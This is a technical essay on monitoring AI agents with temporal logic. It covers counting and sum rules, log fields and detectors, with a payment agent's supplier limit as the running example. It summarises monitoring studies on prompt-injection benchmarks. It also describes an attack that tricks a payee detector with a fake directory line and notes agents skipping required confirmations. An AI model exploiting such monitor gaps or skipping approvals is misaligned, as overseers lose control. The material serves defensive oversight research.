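Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define "$\varphi$ happens at least $n$ times" by nesting "eventually":

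$$\mathsf F^{\ge 1}\varphi=\mathsf F\,\varphi,\qquad \mathsf F^{\ge n+1}\varphi=\mathsf F(\varphi\wedge\mathsf X\,\mathsf F^{\ge n}\varphi)$$

The "next" moves past the event just counted, so the formula cannot count it twice. "At most three payments" is the negation of "at least four":

$$\neg\mathsf F(\mathit{paid}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F(\mathit{paid}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F(\mathit{paid}\wedge\mathsf X\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid})))$$

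Each additional payment adds a layer, so a limit of 500 payments takes 501 layers. *Counting CTL* (Meyer, Laroussinie and Petonnet, 2010) shows the same problem with a cash machine that must pay out nothing after three errors. Its counting operator replaces the nested layers with the single condition that the number of errors is at least 3. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) adds such conditions to LTL, and a program can still decide whether at least one trace satisfies a given formula.

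A rolling window takes more memory, because old events drop out of it. To check the next step against the rule "fewer than three payments in any 30 steps", a monitor needs the positions of any payments in the last 29 steps. There may have been none (1 case), one (29 positions) or two ($29\cdot 28/2=406$ pairs), which makes 436 cases. The smallest possible machine also has 436 states. It needs an extra state for "violated", but it saves one because a single payment in the oldest of the 29 steps can be treated as no payment, since two more payments no longer fit into the same window.

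For "fewer than $k$ events in any $w$ steps", the number of cases is $\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{w-1}{i}$:

| Rule | Cases to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 in any 30 steps | 436 |
| Fewer than 3 in any 365 steps | 66,431 |
| Fewer than 6 in any 30 steps | 146,596 |
| Fewer than 11 in any 30 steps | 36,519,556 |

These numbers matter only for a machine that lists every state. An ordinary program can enforce "fewer than three" by storing the positions of the last two payments.

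Counting thirty steps is also different from measuring thirty days. STL's time limits come from metric interval temporal logic (MITL), and Ho (2018) points out in *Revisiting Timed Logics with Automata Modalities* that MITL cannot express "at least three times within the next 10 time units". Nesting operators does not help, because each nested operator measures time from the previous event, so the three events do not share a deadline. Researchers have therefore added operators that count events within an interval. One of Ho's examples is a heart implant that checks for between 120 and 150 beats in a minute. Ho and Madnani (2024) report in *When Do You Start Counting?* that adding the basic counting operators to MITL does not change the worst-case complexity class of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

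*Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) describes operators for the average or maximum number of events per hour over the last ten hours. Cumulative-time STL adds up how long a condition holds, as in "the account is overdrawn for at most 5 of any 30 days". Neither extension adds up payment amounts.

### Odd and even

Suppose an agent runs a water plant, and the log records *toggle* whenever the agent opens or closes a valve, without recording which. The valve starts closed, so it is open after an odd number of toggles. The agent may start the pump only while the valve is open. A reward machine for this rule needs one state for "open", one for "closed" and one for a violation.

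No LTL formula expresses this rule. Pierre Wolper introduced the proof technique in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983), where he applied it to the rule "$p$ holds at every even position". For the valve, let $s_i$ be the trace with $i$ toggles, then one step with *pump*, then nothing more. The claim is that a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on every $s_i$ with $i>n$. The proof goes through the ways to build a formula:

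- A proposition depends only on the first step, which is a toggle in all these traces.
- "Not", "and" and "or" combine values that are the same on all these traces, so the result is also the same.
- $\mathsf X\,\varphi$ is true on $s_i$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true on $s_{i-1}$. Since $\varphi$ has one "next" fewer, the claim already covers it.
- $\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$ is true on $s_{i+1}$ if $\psi$ is true there, or if $\varphi$ is true there and $\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$ is true on $s_i$. If $\psi$ is true on all these traces, so is the "until". If both parts are false, the "until" is false on all of them. If only $\varphi$ is true, the "until" has the same value on $s_{i+1}$ as on $s_i$, and therefore on all of them.

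A formula for the pump rule would contain some number $n$ of "next" operators, so it would have the same truth value on $s_{n+1}$ and $s_{n+2}$, although the valve is open at the end of one and closed at the end of the other.

The general result behind this is that, over finite traces, LTL defines exactly the star-free sets. A set of finite traces is regular if a finite-state machine can recognise it. It is star-free if it can be built from single steps using union, complement and concatenation, without the "star" that stands for any number of repetitions. The standard example of a set that is regular but not star-free is $(aa)^*$, the sequences made up of an even number of $a$'s. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) also uses this example. A machine for a star-free set eventually settles if it reads the same input repeatedly,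 whereas the valve machine alternates between two states for as long as the toggles continue.

The same problem could arise for a payment agent with a rule such as "a person audits every tenth payment". The machine has to count payments in a cycle of ten, which LTL cannot express.

Alsmann and colleagues analyse one extension of LTL that adds propositions such as "this position is even". This handles Wolper's example but not the valve. The agent may do any number of other things between two toggles, so the position does not determine how many toggles there have been. The valve needs an operator that counts the toggles themselves, modulo some number. Ho and Madnani report that adding such operators to LTL does not change its worst-case complexity class.

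The simplest solution is a detector that reports *open* and changes its output at every toggle. The rule then becomes $\mathsf G(\mathit{pump}\to\mathit{open})$, which is ordinary LTL. However, a single missed toggle would reverse every later answer.

### Totals without an upper limit

Suppose the agent also manages a client's account and must never pay out more than has come in. For simplicity, each step either adds €1 (*in*) or removes €1 (*out*).

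No finite-state machine can enforce this rule. Suppose one with $n$ states could. Run it on $n+1$ histories, with $0, 1, \dots, n$ deposits. There are more histories than states, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ deposits and $i<j$, must leave the machine in the same state. Now let the agent pay out €1 exactly $j$ times. This is allowed after $j$ deposits but violates the rule after $i$. The machine starts from the same state and reads the same payments in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

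Adding states only delays the error. LTL fails too, because every LTL formula translates into a finite-state machine. Reward machines also fail. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated agent that must observe the symbol A some number of times, then B, and then C exactly as many times as it observed A.

Bester and colleagues add counters to the reward machine. On each transition, the machine can check whether a counter is zero and add or subtract a fixed number. One counter is enough for the client's account. It goes up by 1 at *in* and down by 1 at *out*. If *out* occurs while the counter is zero, the machine moves to a rejecting state with a penalty.

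The counter adds almost no work for a monitor, but it makes learning harder because the agent has to learn what to do for each value. In a training run of at most 1,000 steps, a counter that goes up by at most 1 per step multiplies the number of situations by up to 1,000, and two such counters multiply it by up to a million. Adding up amounts increases the number further. If a deposit can be any whole number of euros up to 10,000, the machine needs a separate input for each amount, and the counter can reach 10 million.

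*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the latest entry. A machine with one stack can express more than a machine with one counter, but less than a machine with two counters, which can simulate any computer program. In one task, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and must return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way there and removes the moves on the way back.

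An agent that sees the whole stack may have to distinguish about 1.5 trillion different stacks for paths of up to 20 moves in four directions. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top $k$ entries. In the maze, the top entry is enough, which leaves five cases (four directions and an empty stack). For the client's account, the machine could put a token on the stack for each euro received. From the top entry, the agent can then tell whether it can pay out another euro, but not whether it can afford a €500 bill.

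Temporal logic can also gain arithmetic directly. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces*, replace propositions with statements about numbers and write $\bigcirc x$ for the value of $x$ at the next step. With $b$ for the balance, and *in* and *out* now standing for amounts, the client's rule is

$$b=0\;\wedge\;\mathsf G(\bigcirc b=b+\mathit{in}-\mathit{out})\;\wedge\;\mathsf G(b\ge 0)$$

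$\bigcirc$ provides all the additional power. Geatti and colleagues prove that without it, a formula can express no more about the order of events than ordinary LTL can, because a proposition could replace each comparison of numbers.

### Sums per supplier over 30 days

The Northgate limit has to add up amounts separately for each supplier, drop payments after 30 days, and apply to suppliers that nobody has listed yet. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, add sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums to MFOTL for rules of this kind. Their main example forbids a user to withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The company's rule has nearly the same form:

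$$\mathsf G\,\forall s\,\forall m.\;\Big(\big[\mathrm{SUM}_a\;a,i.\;\mathsf O_{[0,30)}\,\mathit{paid}(s,a,i)\big](m;s)\wedge\neg\mathsf O\,\mathit{approved}(s)\Big)\to m\le 10{,}000$$

Here $\mathit{paid}(s,a,i)$ means that the agent paid supplier $s$ the amount $a$ in transaction $i$. $\mathsf O_{[0,30)}\,\mathit{paid}(s,a,i)$ collects all payments from today and the 29 days before, and $\mathrm{SUM}_a$ adds up their amounts for each supplier to give the total $m$. The whole formula means that if nobody has ever approved a supplier, the agent has paid it at most €10,000 in the last 30 days.

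On day 24, $m$ reaches €10,500 for Northgate, which nobody has approved yet, so the monitor reports a violation and names Northgate and the amount.

The transaction number distinguishes payments of the same amount. MFOTL collects payments in a set, which contains each element only once, so without the number, three instalments of €3,500 would count as one and the total would be €3,500 instead of €10,500. Basin and colleagues distinguish payments by their time, but this fails if the agent makes two equal payments at the same time. Transaction numbers can also prevent double counting. If a transfer and its bank receipt carry the same number and amount, the set contains them only once.

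Approvals that a manager can withdraw need the operator $\mathsf S$, "since". The formula $\neg\mathit{revoked}(s)\;\mathsf S\;\mathit{approved}(s)$ means that somebody approved the supplier and nobody has withdrawn the approval since then. The company would use this formula in place of $\mathsf O\,\mathit{approved}(s)$. Basin and colleagues use the same construction for credit limits that users can switch on and off.

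The formula groups payments by the supplier name it receives, so a supplier that appears under two names has two totals and two limits.

This logic can also express the client's account rule, as a comparison of two sums without a time limit. When there are several clients and the sums are grouped by client, a client with no deposits has no deposit total, rather than a total of zero. A formula that looks for clients whose payouts exceed their deposits therefore misses a client for whom the agent paid out money before any came in. The company can avoid this by recording a deposit of €0 when it opens each account.

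Basin and colleagues tested their monitor on artificial logs from 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. For the $10,000 rule, it took 48 seconds on a desktop computer to process 2,000 days, or about 5 million withdrawals. It used less than 50 MB of memory however long the log was, because it can discard withdrawals older than 31 days. The database PostgreSQL took 1,650 seconds for the same task. STREAM, a program designed for continuous data, took 14 seconds, but it failed on two of the six rules tested, including one in which users set their own limits.

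Some rules compare sums with each other. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) tests a monitor that detects when one user accounts for more than half of all withdrawals within a time window. On logs of 2,000 to 20,000 events, running time grew in proportion to the length of the log, and memory use stayed roughly constant. The test had only three users, so it shows little about how the monitor would perform for a company with thousands of suppliers.

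### What arithmetic costs

A monitor that gives the verdicts of Bauer and colleagues has to reason about all possible future payments, which can be impossible, even though adding up past payments is easy for a computer.

*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) proves that no program can always find the right verdict if rules may compare numbers from different steps. Such a rule can describe the run of a machine with two counters, which can simulate any program. Deciding whether some continuation satisfies the rule would therefore require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a certain point, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

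The problem does have a solution if every comparison is within a single step. The rule $\mathsf G(x\le 10{,}000)$ meets this condition if the accounting system writes the 30-day total $x$ into the log. Felli and colleagues also identify classes of rules with comparisons across steps for which a monitor needs only finitely many formulas to summarise the past. In one of their examples, a monitor looks for bidders in online auctions who drive up the price for the seller, for instance by raising the last bid by at least 20% when the auction is nearly over.

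The monitor by Basin and colleagues avoids the problem by using only the past to calculate, at each step, whether the rule is broken. Ignoring the future matters little for a spending limit, because the violation occurs at the step where the total passes the limit. But, like TRAC, the monitor can miss a conflict between two departments' rules until the agent has broken one of them.

Even this monitor does not accept every formula. It reports violations as a list of names and values, so the list has to be finite. It would reject the condition "nobody has approved $s$" on its own, because infinitely many names have never been approved. The company's rule avoids this problem because its sum restricts $s$ to suppliers that the agent has paid in the last 30 days.

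Proving before deployment that an agent will always obey a sum rule is much harder than monitoring the rule while the agent runs. *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) shows that adding conditions such as "the sum of $v$ so far is at least $c$" to LTL makes it impossible in general to decide whether a system satisfies a formula. Decker, Habermehl and colleagues (2017) report the same for a version of LTL with counting, even if the system has finitely many states. The question becomes decidable for "flat" systems, in which no state lies on more than one loop. A payment agent is not flat, because it can return to the same waiting state after paying any of its suppliers.

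So a company can monitor its limit while the agent runs, but should not expect a general-purpose tool to prove in advance that the agent will stay within it.

### Whether finite bounds settle the matter

One could argue that these limits of finite-state machines never matter in practice, because every computer has finite memory and every company has finite money, so any real rule about totals is a finite-state rule. The same argument applies to the language model inside an agent. Alsmann and colleagues note that state space models, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, recognise only regular languages if they calculate with a fixed number of bits.

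The reply is mathematically correct. If the client's account can never hold more than €1 million, a machine with one state for each possible balance enforces the rule. But this works only if the balance never actually exceeds that limit. Suppose the machine stops counting at €1 million, the client deposits €1.5 million, and the agent pays out €1.2 million. The machine then reports an overdraft, although €300,000 remains in the account.

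If runs also had a maximum length, LTL could express even the valve rule, because the formula could list every permitted trace. But nobody could read such a formula, and an agent with standing authority has no maximum run length.

The size of the machine is the bigger problem. With one supplier, amounts in whole euros, and one step per day, a machine for the 30-day limit has to distinguish every way of spreading up to €10,000 over the last 29 days. There are $\binom{10029}{29}\approx 1.2\times 10^{85}$ ways, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A second supplier squares that number. A program can keep the same information for one supplier as a list of 29 daily totals, which fits into 283 bits. That program is also a finite-state machine in principle, but it stores its state as numbers instead of listing every possible state in advance.

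For monitoring, the company should therefore write the sum in MFOTL, or calculate it in a detector and use LTL for the rest. Training an agent with a reward machine is harder, because a learning algorithm that treats each state separately has to visit a state to learn about it. Rounding every payment to a multiple of €500 still leaves about 28 trillion ways to spread the payments over 29 days. The designer could give the agent only the current total, which has 21 possible values after rounding. The agent would then know how much it can pay today, but not when older payments will drop out of the window and let it pay more.

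## Deciding what the agent's log must record

To add up payments over 30 days, a monitor needs each payment's supplier, amount, date and transaction number. It can get these only from the log, so the company has to choose the log's contents before the agent starts work. An auditor who discovers a year later that the log has no amounts may be unable to recover them.

### When a log is sufficient

Suppose the log records each call to the payment tool and the supplier's name, but not the amount. Northgate's instalments of €4,000, €3,500 and €3,000, which break the limit, then produce the same log as three payments of €1,000 on the same days, which stay within it. Any monitor that reads only this log, even a very capable language model, must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

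Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states the general condition. Let $H$ be the set of histories that can occur, $\mathit{obs}(\tau)$ what the monitor receives from history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer for it. The monitor receives enough information if

$$\forall \tau,\tau'\in H:\quad \mathit{obs}(\tau)=\mathit{obs}(\tau')\;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau)=b(\tau')$$

A function that always gives the correct answer from the observations exists if and only if this condition holds. If it fails, two histories produce the same observations but need different answers, as in the example, so no function can be right for both. If it holds, all histories that produce the same observations have the same answer, and the function can return that answer. The proof does not provide a program for computing the function.

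The condition depends on which histories can occur. If the payment tool refuses any transfer above €3,000 and the agent has called it three times, Northgate has received at most €9,000, so the monitor does not need the amounts.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes the same problem from an auditor's side. If a field that a rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the paper calls the rule "undecidable" from that log, however many events the log contains. This differs from a monitor's "undecided" verdict, which a later event may settle. The paper also notes that a gap in a log is ambiguous. If the log contains no approval for Northgate, perhaps nobody gave one or nobody recorded it.

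### Five rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much monitoring existing logs support by replaying three public collections of agent runs through MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. The first collection, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can divert an agent from its task. STAC contains 483 chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

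They wrote five rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain class of action. The rule for destructive actions is

$$\mathsf G\,\forall a.\;\big(\mathit{destructive}(a)\to\mathsf O\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big)$$

and the other four replace *destructive* with another class. A program assigned tools to classes by looking for keywords in their names. For AgentDojo, the main results come from runs by GPT-4o, a model from May 2024:

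| Action that needs approval | Examples | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing a device or setting | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

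On STAC, the rules flagged 347 chains, or 71.8%. Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same number, so the result is not specific to MonPoly. On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe R-Judge records involve harmful text, such as dangerous advice or a privacy leak, which a rule about types of action cannot detect.

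In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the last harmful call, early enough for someone to intervene. But the rules raise too many false alarms for automatic blocking to be practical. If 10 runs in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the five rules would catch about 7 of those 10 and flag about 290 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules only to choose runs for a person to review. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 123 harmless runs, and its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

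The banking tasks had the most false alarms, because a banking agent's job is to move money. On these tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

### Why the approval condition had no effect

The rules should have separated approved actions from unapproved ones, but the logs contained almost no approvals:

| Share of runs or records with | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
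|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| A recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| The object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamps | none | none | none |
| The state before and after | none | none | none |

If *approved* is never true, the rule for destructive actions reduces to $\mathsf G\,\forall a.\,\neg\mathit{destructive}(a)$, "the agent never deletes anything". A keyword filter would have given the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. The 70.1% therefore reflects the recognition of risky types of action and is little evidence about temporal logic.

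In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve what it proposes. A user who begins with "pay this bill" has arguably approved the payment already, but the rules ignore that first message. In STAC, users send 2.61 messages on average. A search of those messages found clear permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

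Without timestamps, a monitor cannot check a limit such as "approved within the last 365 days". Counting log entries instead can produce errors. Ferrando points out that if a filter discards some entries before they reach the monitor, an old approval appears more recent than it is.

Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test time limits. With a 24-hour limit on consent, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export when it was made after 48 hours. This confirms that the logic handles time correctly when the data exist, but it doesn't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

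### Logs from agents that ask first

Approvals are easy to find in some agent logs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent's instructions require it to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order or a booking. In the 1,980 runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined, the simulated customers sent an average of 7.08 messages per run. They gave explicit permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC chains.

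None of the 26 tools in these runs is an approval tool. Permission appears only in the conversation, so a monitor needs a detector that can interpret text. The test also has no labelled attacks, so nobody can use it to measure how well the five rules detect them. A collection with this kind of conversation and AgentDojo's attack labels would test temporal rules much better than any of the three collections that Kekatos and colleagues replayed.

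An approval field in the log is useful only if somebody has a chance to approve. If the payment agent never asks a manager, the field stays empty. Checking only the result does not help either. Yao and colleagues score a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they note that an agent can get a full score even if it skips a required confirmation.

### Using earlier account data

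Where approvals are missing, other parts of the history can partly replace them. Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that allows a transfer only to a payee who appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data:

$$\mathsf G\,\forall p.\;\big(\mathit{transfer}(p)\to\mathsf O\,\mathit{known}(p)\big)$$

On the banking tasks, the general rule about money flagged 44% of harmless runs, and this one flagged 24%. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which allows only recipients from the user's contact data, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

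The fall from 44% to 24% is a difference of only 5 runs out of 25. A comparison on 700 harmless banking runs by many different models is more convincing. In those runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms, and it cannot add any because it flags a transfer only if the general rule does too.

For the company, this rule would be both too strict and too lenient. It would flag the first payment to every new supplier, even one that a manager had approved that morning. Once Northgate appeared in the account history, the rule would allow payments of any size to it. A known payee is not necessarily an approved one, so the payee rule is a stopgap for logs that don't record approvals.

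Kekatos and colleagues then added information to the banking logs one level at a time and recorded which rules a monitor could check:

| The log contains | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| … and the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| … and the source of each value | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| … and an approval number | no result: 0 of 1,545 runs have one | |
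| … and the time and state | no result: no message has a timestamp | |

The log should record where each value came from, because log content can be falsified and a monitor should trust a value only if it was returned by a lookup that the agent itself made. Recording sources may look pointless in the third row because an evaluation without an adversary cannot show this benefit.

### The twelve proposed fields

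Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | When the event happened, and in which session |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what, and with which tool |
| `object`, `recipient` | What the action affected, and who received something |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from, and how far to trust that origin |
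| `approval_id` | Which approval the action relies on |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What the action changed |

They argue that recording all of this adds little overhead, because the software already has the information when the tool call happens. A system cited by Nian and colleagues gives some support for this. It intercepts each call, checks it and writes a signed record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

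According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), links that trace where data came from take more resources to record and search at scale than any other part of a log. Recording a computer's full state after every step is usually impractical.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces logging overhead by recording only the parts of the state that a rule mentions. In 800 attack tasks, its LTL rules found a successful attack in 93.8% of cases when the log included these states throughout the run. The figure fell to 73.9% with only the final state and to 47.0% with tool calls alone. Some harmful changes disappear before the run ends, and others never show up in a tool call. For a payment agent, the account balance before and after each step would be small and useful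 to record.

A fuller log also creates a privacy risk, because it collects personal data and confidential messages in one place. The company can leave some of this out. For example, if a trusted program checks a manager's credentials, the company needs to log only the result, as Ferrando notes. But if the company stores only a detector's results for emails and later finds a fault in the detector, it cannot run a corrected version on the old emails.

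### Actions for which no proposition exists

Even a complete log entry has no effect on the verdict if no proposition covers it. In Kekatos and colleagues' study, 136 of the 483 STAC chains end in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a spam rule, editing a calendar or adding text to an existing file. The log contains these calls, but the translation into a trace drops them because no keyword matches, so the monitor receives the same trace as if the agent had only read a file.

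Somebody could add "changes a calendar" as a sixth class, but in an open world the next tool may do something that no class in a fixed list of propositions covers. Longer lists also bring more false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand and found that the keywords had put 47 of them in the right class. When they added the classes that the keywords had missed, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, and false alarms rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. On STAC, detection rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%, so most of the uncovered actions remained uncovered.

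One partial solution is to add a proposition that covers anything not on the list. *AgentTrust* (2026) sorts actions into ten named types, such as deleting a file or querying a database, and an eleventh called "unknown". Its "review" verdict sends an action to a person or to a second set of rules. A company could send every unknown action to review, so that a new tool at least gets noticed.

This works only if the action matches no known type. If the agent buys Northgate a gift card through an ordinary web service, the purchase falls under "API call", one of the ten named types, and "unknown" stays false. When the types are broad, few actions are unknown, but the log records little about what happened.

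For money, the company can instead check an action's effect on the balance. If the balance falls and no recorded payment explains the difference, the agent has spent money in a way the list does not cover. This check would catch the gift card even if nobody had thought to list gift cards. It would not show that Northgate received the card, so a person would still have to find out whose total to increase.

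### What newer agents change

GPT-4o is more than two years old, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. Across the 22 models with published AgentDojo runs, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. An agent that resists more attacks or asks for confirmation more often would produce different runs and rates.

A newer model would not supply the missing fields, because neither a better agent nor a better monitor can recover a timestamp that the surrounding software never wrote. Ferrando's condition also applies to any model. However, some current products record much more than these benchmarks did. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, lists timestamps, session numbers, an identifier for each tool call, and the origin of each permission, such as a user's decision or a setting.

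The defaults would still not be enough for a payment rule. The payee and amount of a transfer are tool-call arguments, which Claude Code leaves out of the exported log unless an administrator turns them on. With the default settings, the company would know precisely when each payment was made, but not its amount or recipient. Even with arguments turned on, Claude Code cuts off values longer than 512 characters.

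A recorded permission also may not come from a manager. In Cowork, another Anthropic agent, an automatic classifier can approve tool calls, and the log lists the source of these decisions as "config", according to Anthropic's documentation. A detector that counted every permission as *approved* would accept a supplier that no person had checked. Event numbers in Cowork also restart when a session resumes, so a monitor that sorts by event number alone could put a payment before the approval that preceded it. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first.

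### The fields the Northgate limit needs

The twelve fields include no amount, although the limit is about nothing else. Their designers wanted a general format, and an amount could go into the description of the object or be calculated from two balances. For this rule, it should have its own field. The full list is short:

| Field | Why the limit needs it |
|---|---|
| Time of the payment | Payments drop out of the total after 30 days |
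| Supplier's vendor number | One supplier may appear under several names |
| Amount and currency | The monitor adds them up |
| Transaction number | It keeps equal payments apart and matches a transfer with its receipt |
| Status | Only completed payments count towards the total |
| Approval: person, supplier, time, any withdrawal | It decides whether the limit applies |
| Source of each value | The monitor can ignore values from untrusted text |

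The status field matters because a requested payment may not go through. If the bank rejects the €3,000 instalment on day 24, Northgate has received €7,500 and the agent has not broken the limit, but the monitor will report a violation if the log records only the tool call. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposed log format, has separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the outcome.

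The log should take the approval from the system where managers give it. Ferrando warns that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval, and that an approval needs a link to the task it covers. Here that link is the vendor number.

The agent will also start many sessions in 30 days, and the monitor has to combine the payments from all of them. The monitor has to keep each approval for as long as it is valid, which may be years.

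## Building the detectors that decide whether a proposition is true

A log with every necessary field still contains no propositions. A detector has to read the entry for day 3 and decide that *paid* is true, or read a manager's email and decide whether *approved* is. There are four main ways to build one, and the choice depends mostly on the form in which the log holds the fact:

| Detector | Input | Suits a proposition such as |
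|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Typed tool calls | "The agent paid vendor 4471" |
| Trained classifier | Text or sensor data, with many labelled examples | "This message is a complaint" |
| Language model | Free text | "The manager approved Northgate" |
| Distance between embeddings | Camera images | "The gripper is holding the cup" |

### Reading typed tool calls

If the agent calls a transfer tool with a vendor number and an amount, a few lines of code can decide whether *paid* is true. The code takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and can be read by an auditor. Errors start when the code has to infer what a tool does from keywords in its name. On the 54 tools that Kekatos and colleagues labelled by hand, 90% of the classes assigned by keyword matching were correct (precision), and it assigned 84% of the classes it should have (recall). The errors were systematic, so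 the detector misclassifies the same tools in every run.

Data in a structured field can also be false. The rule that allows transfers only to known payees needs a detector that looks for the payee in earlier account data. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each of 403 banking runs that this rule had flagged, listing the attacker's account in the format of a directory entry. In 94% of the runs, the detector accepted the attacker as a known payee. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect. The attack stopped working once the detector accepted payees only from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had made. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still pass as a known payee.

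### Training a classifier

One way to interpret text is to train a small model on labelled examples, and a larger model can supply the labels. *MENTOR*, the system that sits between an agent and its tools, gives each free-text tool result one label from a short list, or none. Its designers tried eight models as labellers and measured the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all three attempts. In a simulated clinic, one agent's share was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but only 2% to 7% with five open-weight models. It was 68% with Qwen3-4B, a small model that the designers had trained on GPT-4.1's labels from other benchmarks.

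In an online shop, the agent completed between 35% and 44% of tasks with each of the eight labellers, so a better labeller does not always lead to more completed tasks. These figures don't measure how accurate the labels were, and a model trained on GPT-4.1's labels also learns the mistakes in them.

A classifier can also learn its own categories. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) trained a network to sort an agent's steps into event types, using only whether each run succeeded or failed. A second network estimates the risk of failure from the sequence of events and raises an alarm when that risk passes a threshold. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs, it caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The alarm is useful as a general warning, but nobody defines the event types in advance, and two quite different actions can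 share one. A company cannot use these types to write a rule about approvals unless somebody first works out which type, if any, corresponds to an approval.

### Having a language model label each step

TRAC, the monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model as its detector. At each step, the model receives a description of the agent's action and a list of propositions, and decides which propositions are true. If a proposition names an item, the prompt tells the model to check whether the agent uses that item. If a proposition names an action, the model checks whether the agent performs it. The monitor then updates the formula by progression without reading any text.

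Alamdari and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings. In the first, a truck with four loading areas delivers 20 packages under rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". In the second, the agent cooks a meal and must examine each item in the step after taking it. In the third, it does a science experiment and must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. Fixed programs read the correct labels from the simulator's state, which gave the following accuracies for the language models:

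| Labeller | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the trucks column, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. The cause is more likely missing information than weak models, since larger models should otherwise have done better. For example, whether a loading area is free depends on earlier steps, but the prompt asks about a single action. If so, giving the labeller the history would help much more than using a newer model.

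### Labelling events or judging the whole log

The main alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask which rules the agent broke. Alamdari and colleagues tested three versions of this judge. The first received the log and the rules in English, the second also received examples of compliance and violation, and the third received those examples plus the correct propositions for every step. They scored each method over 40 runs by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

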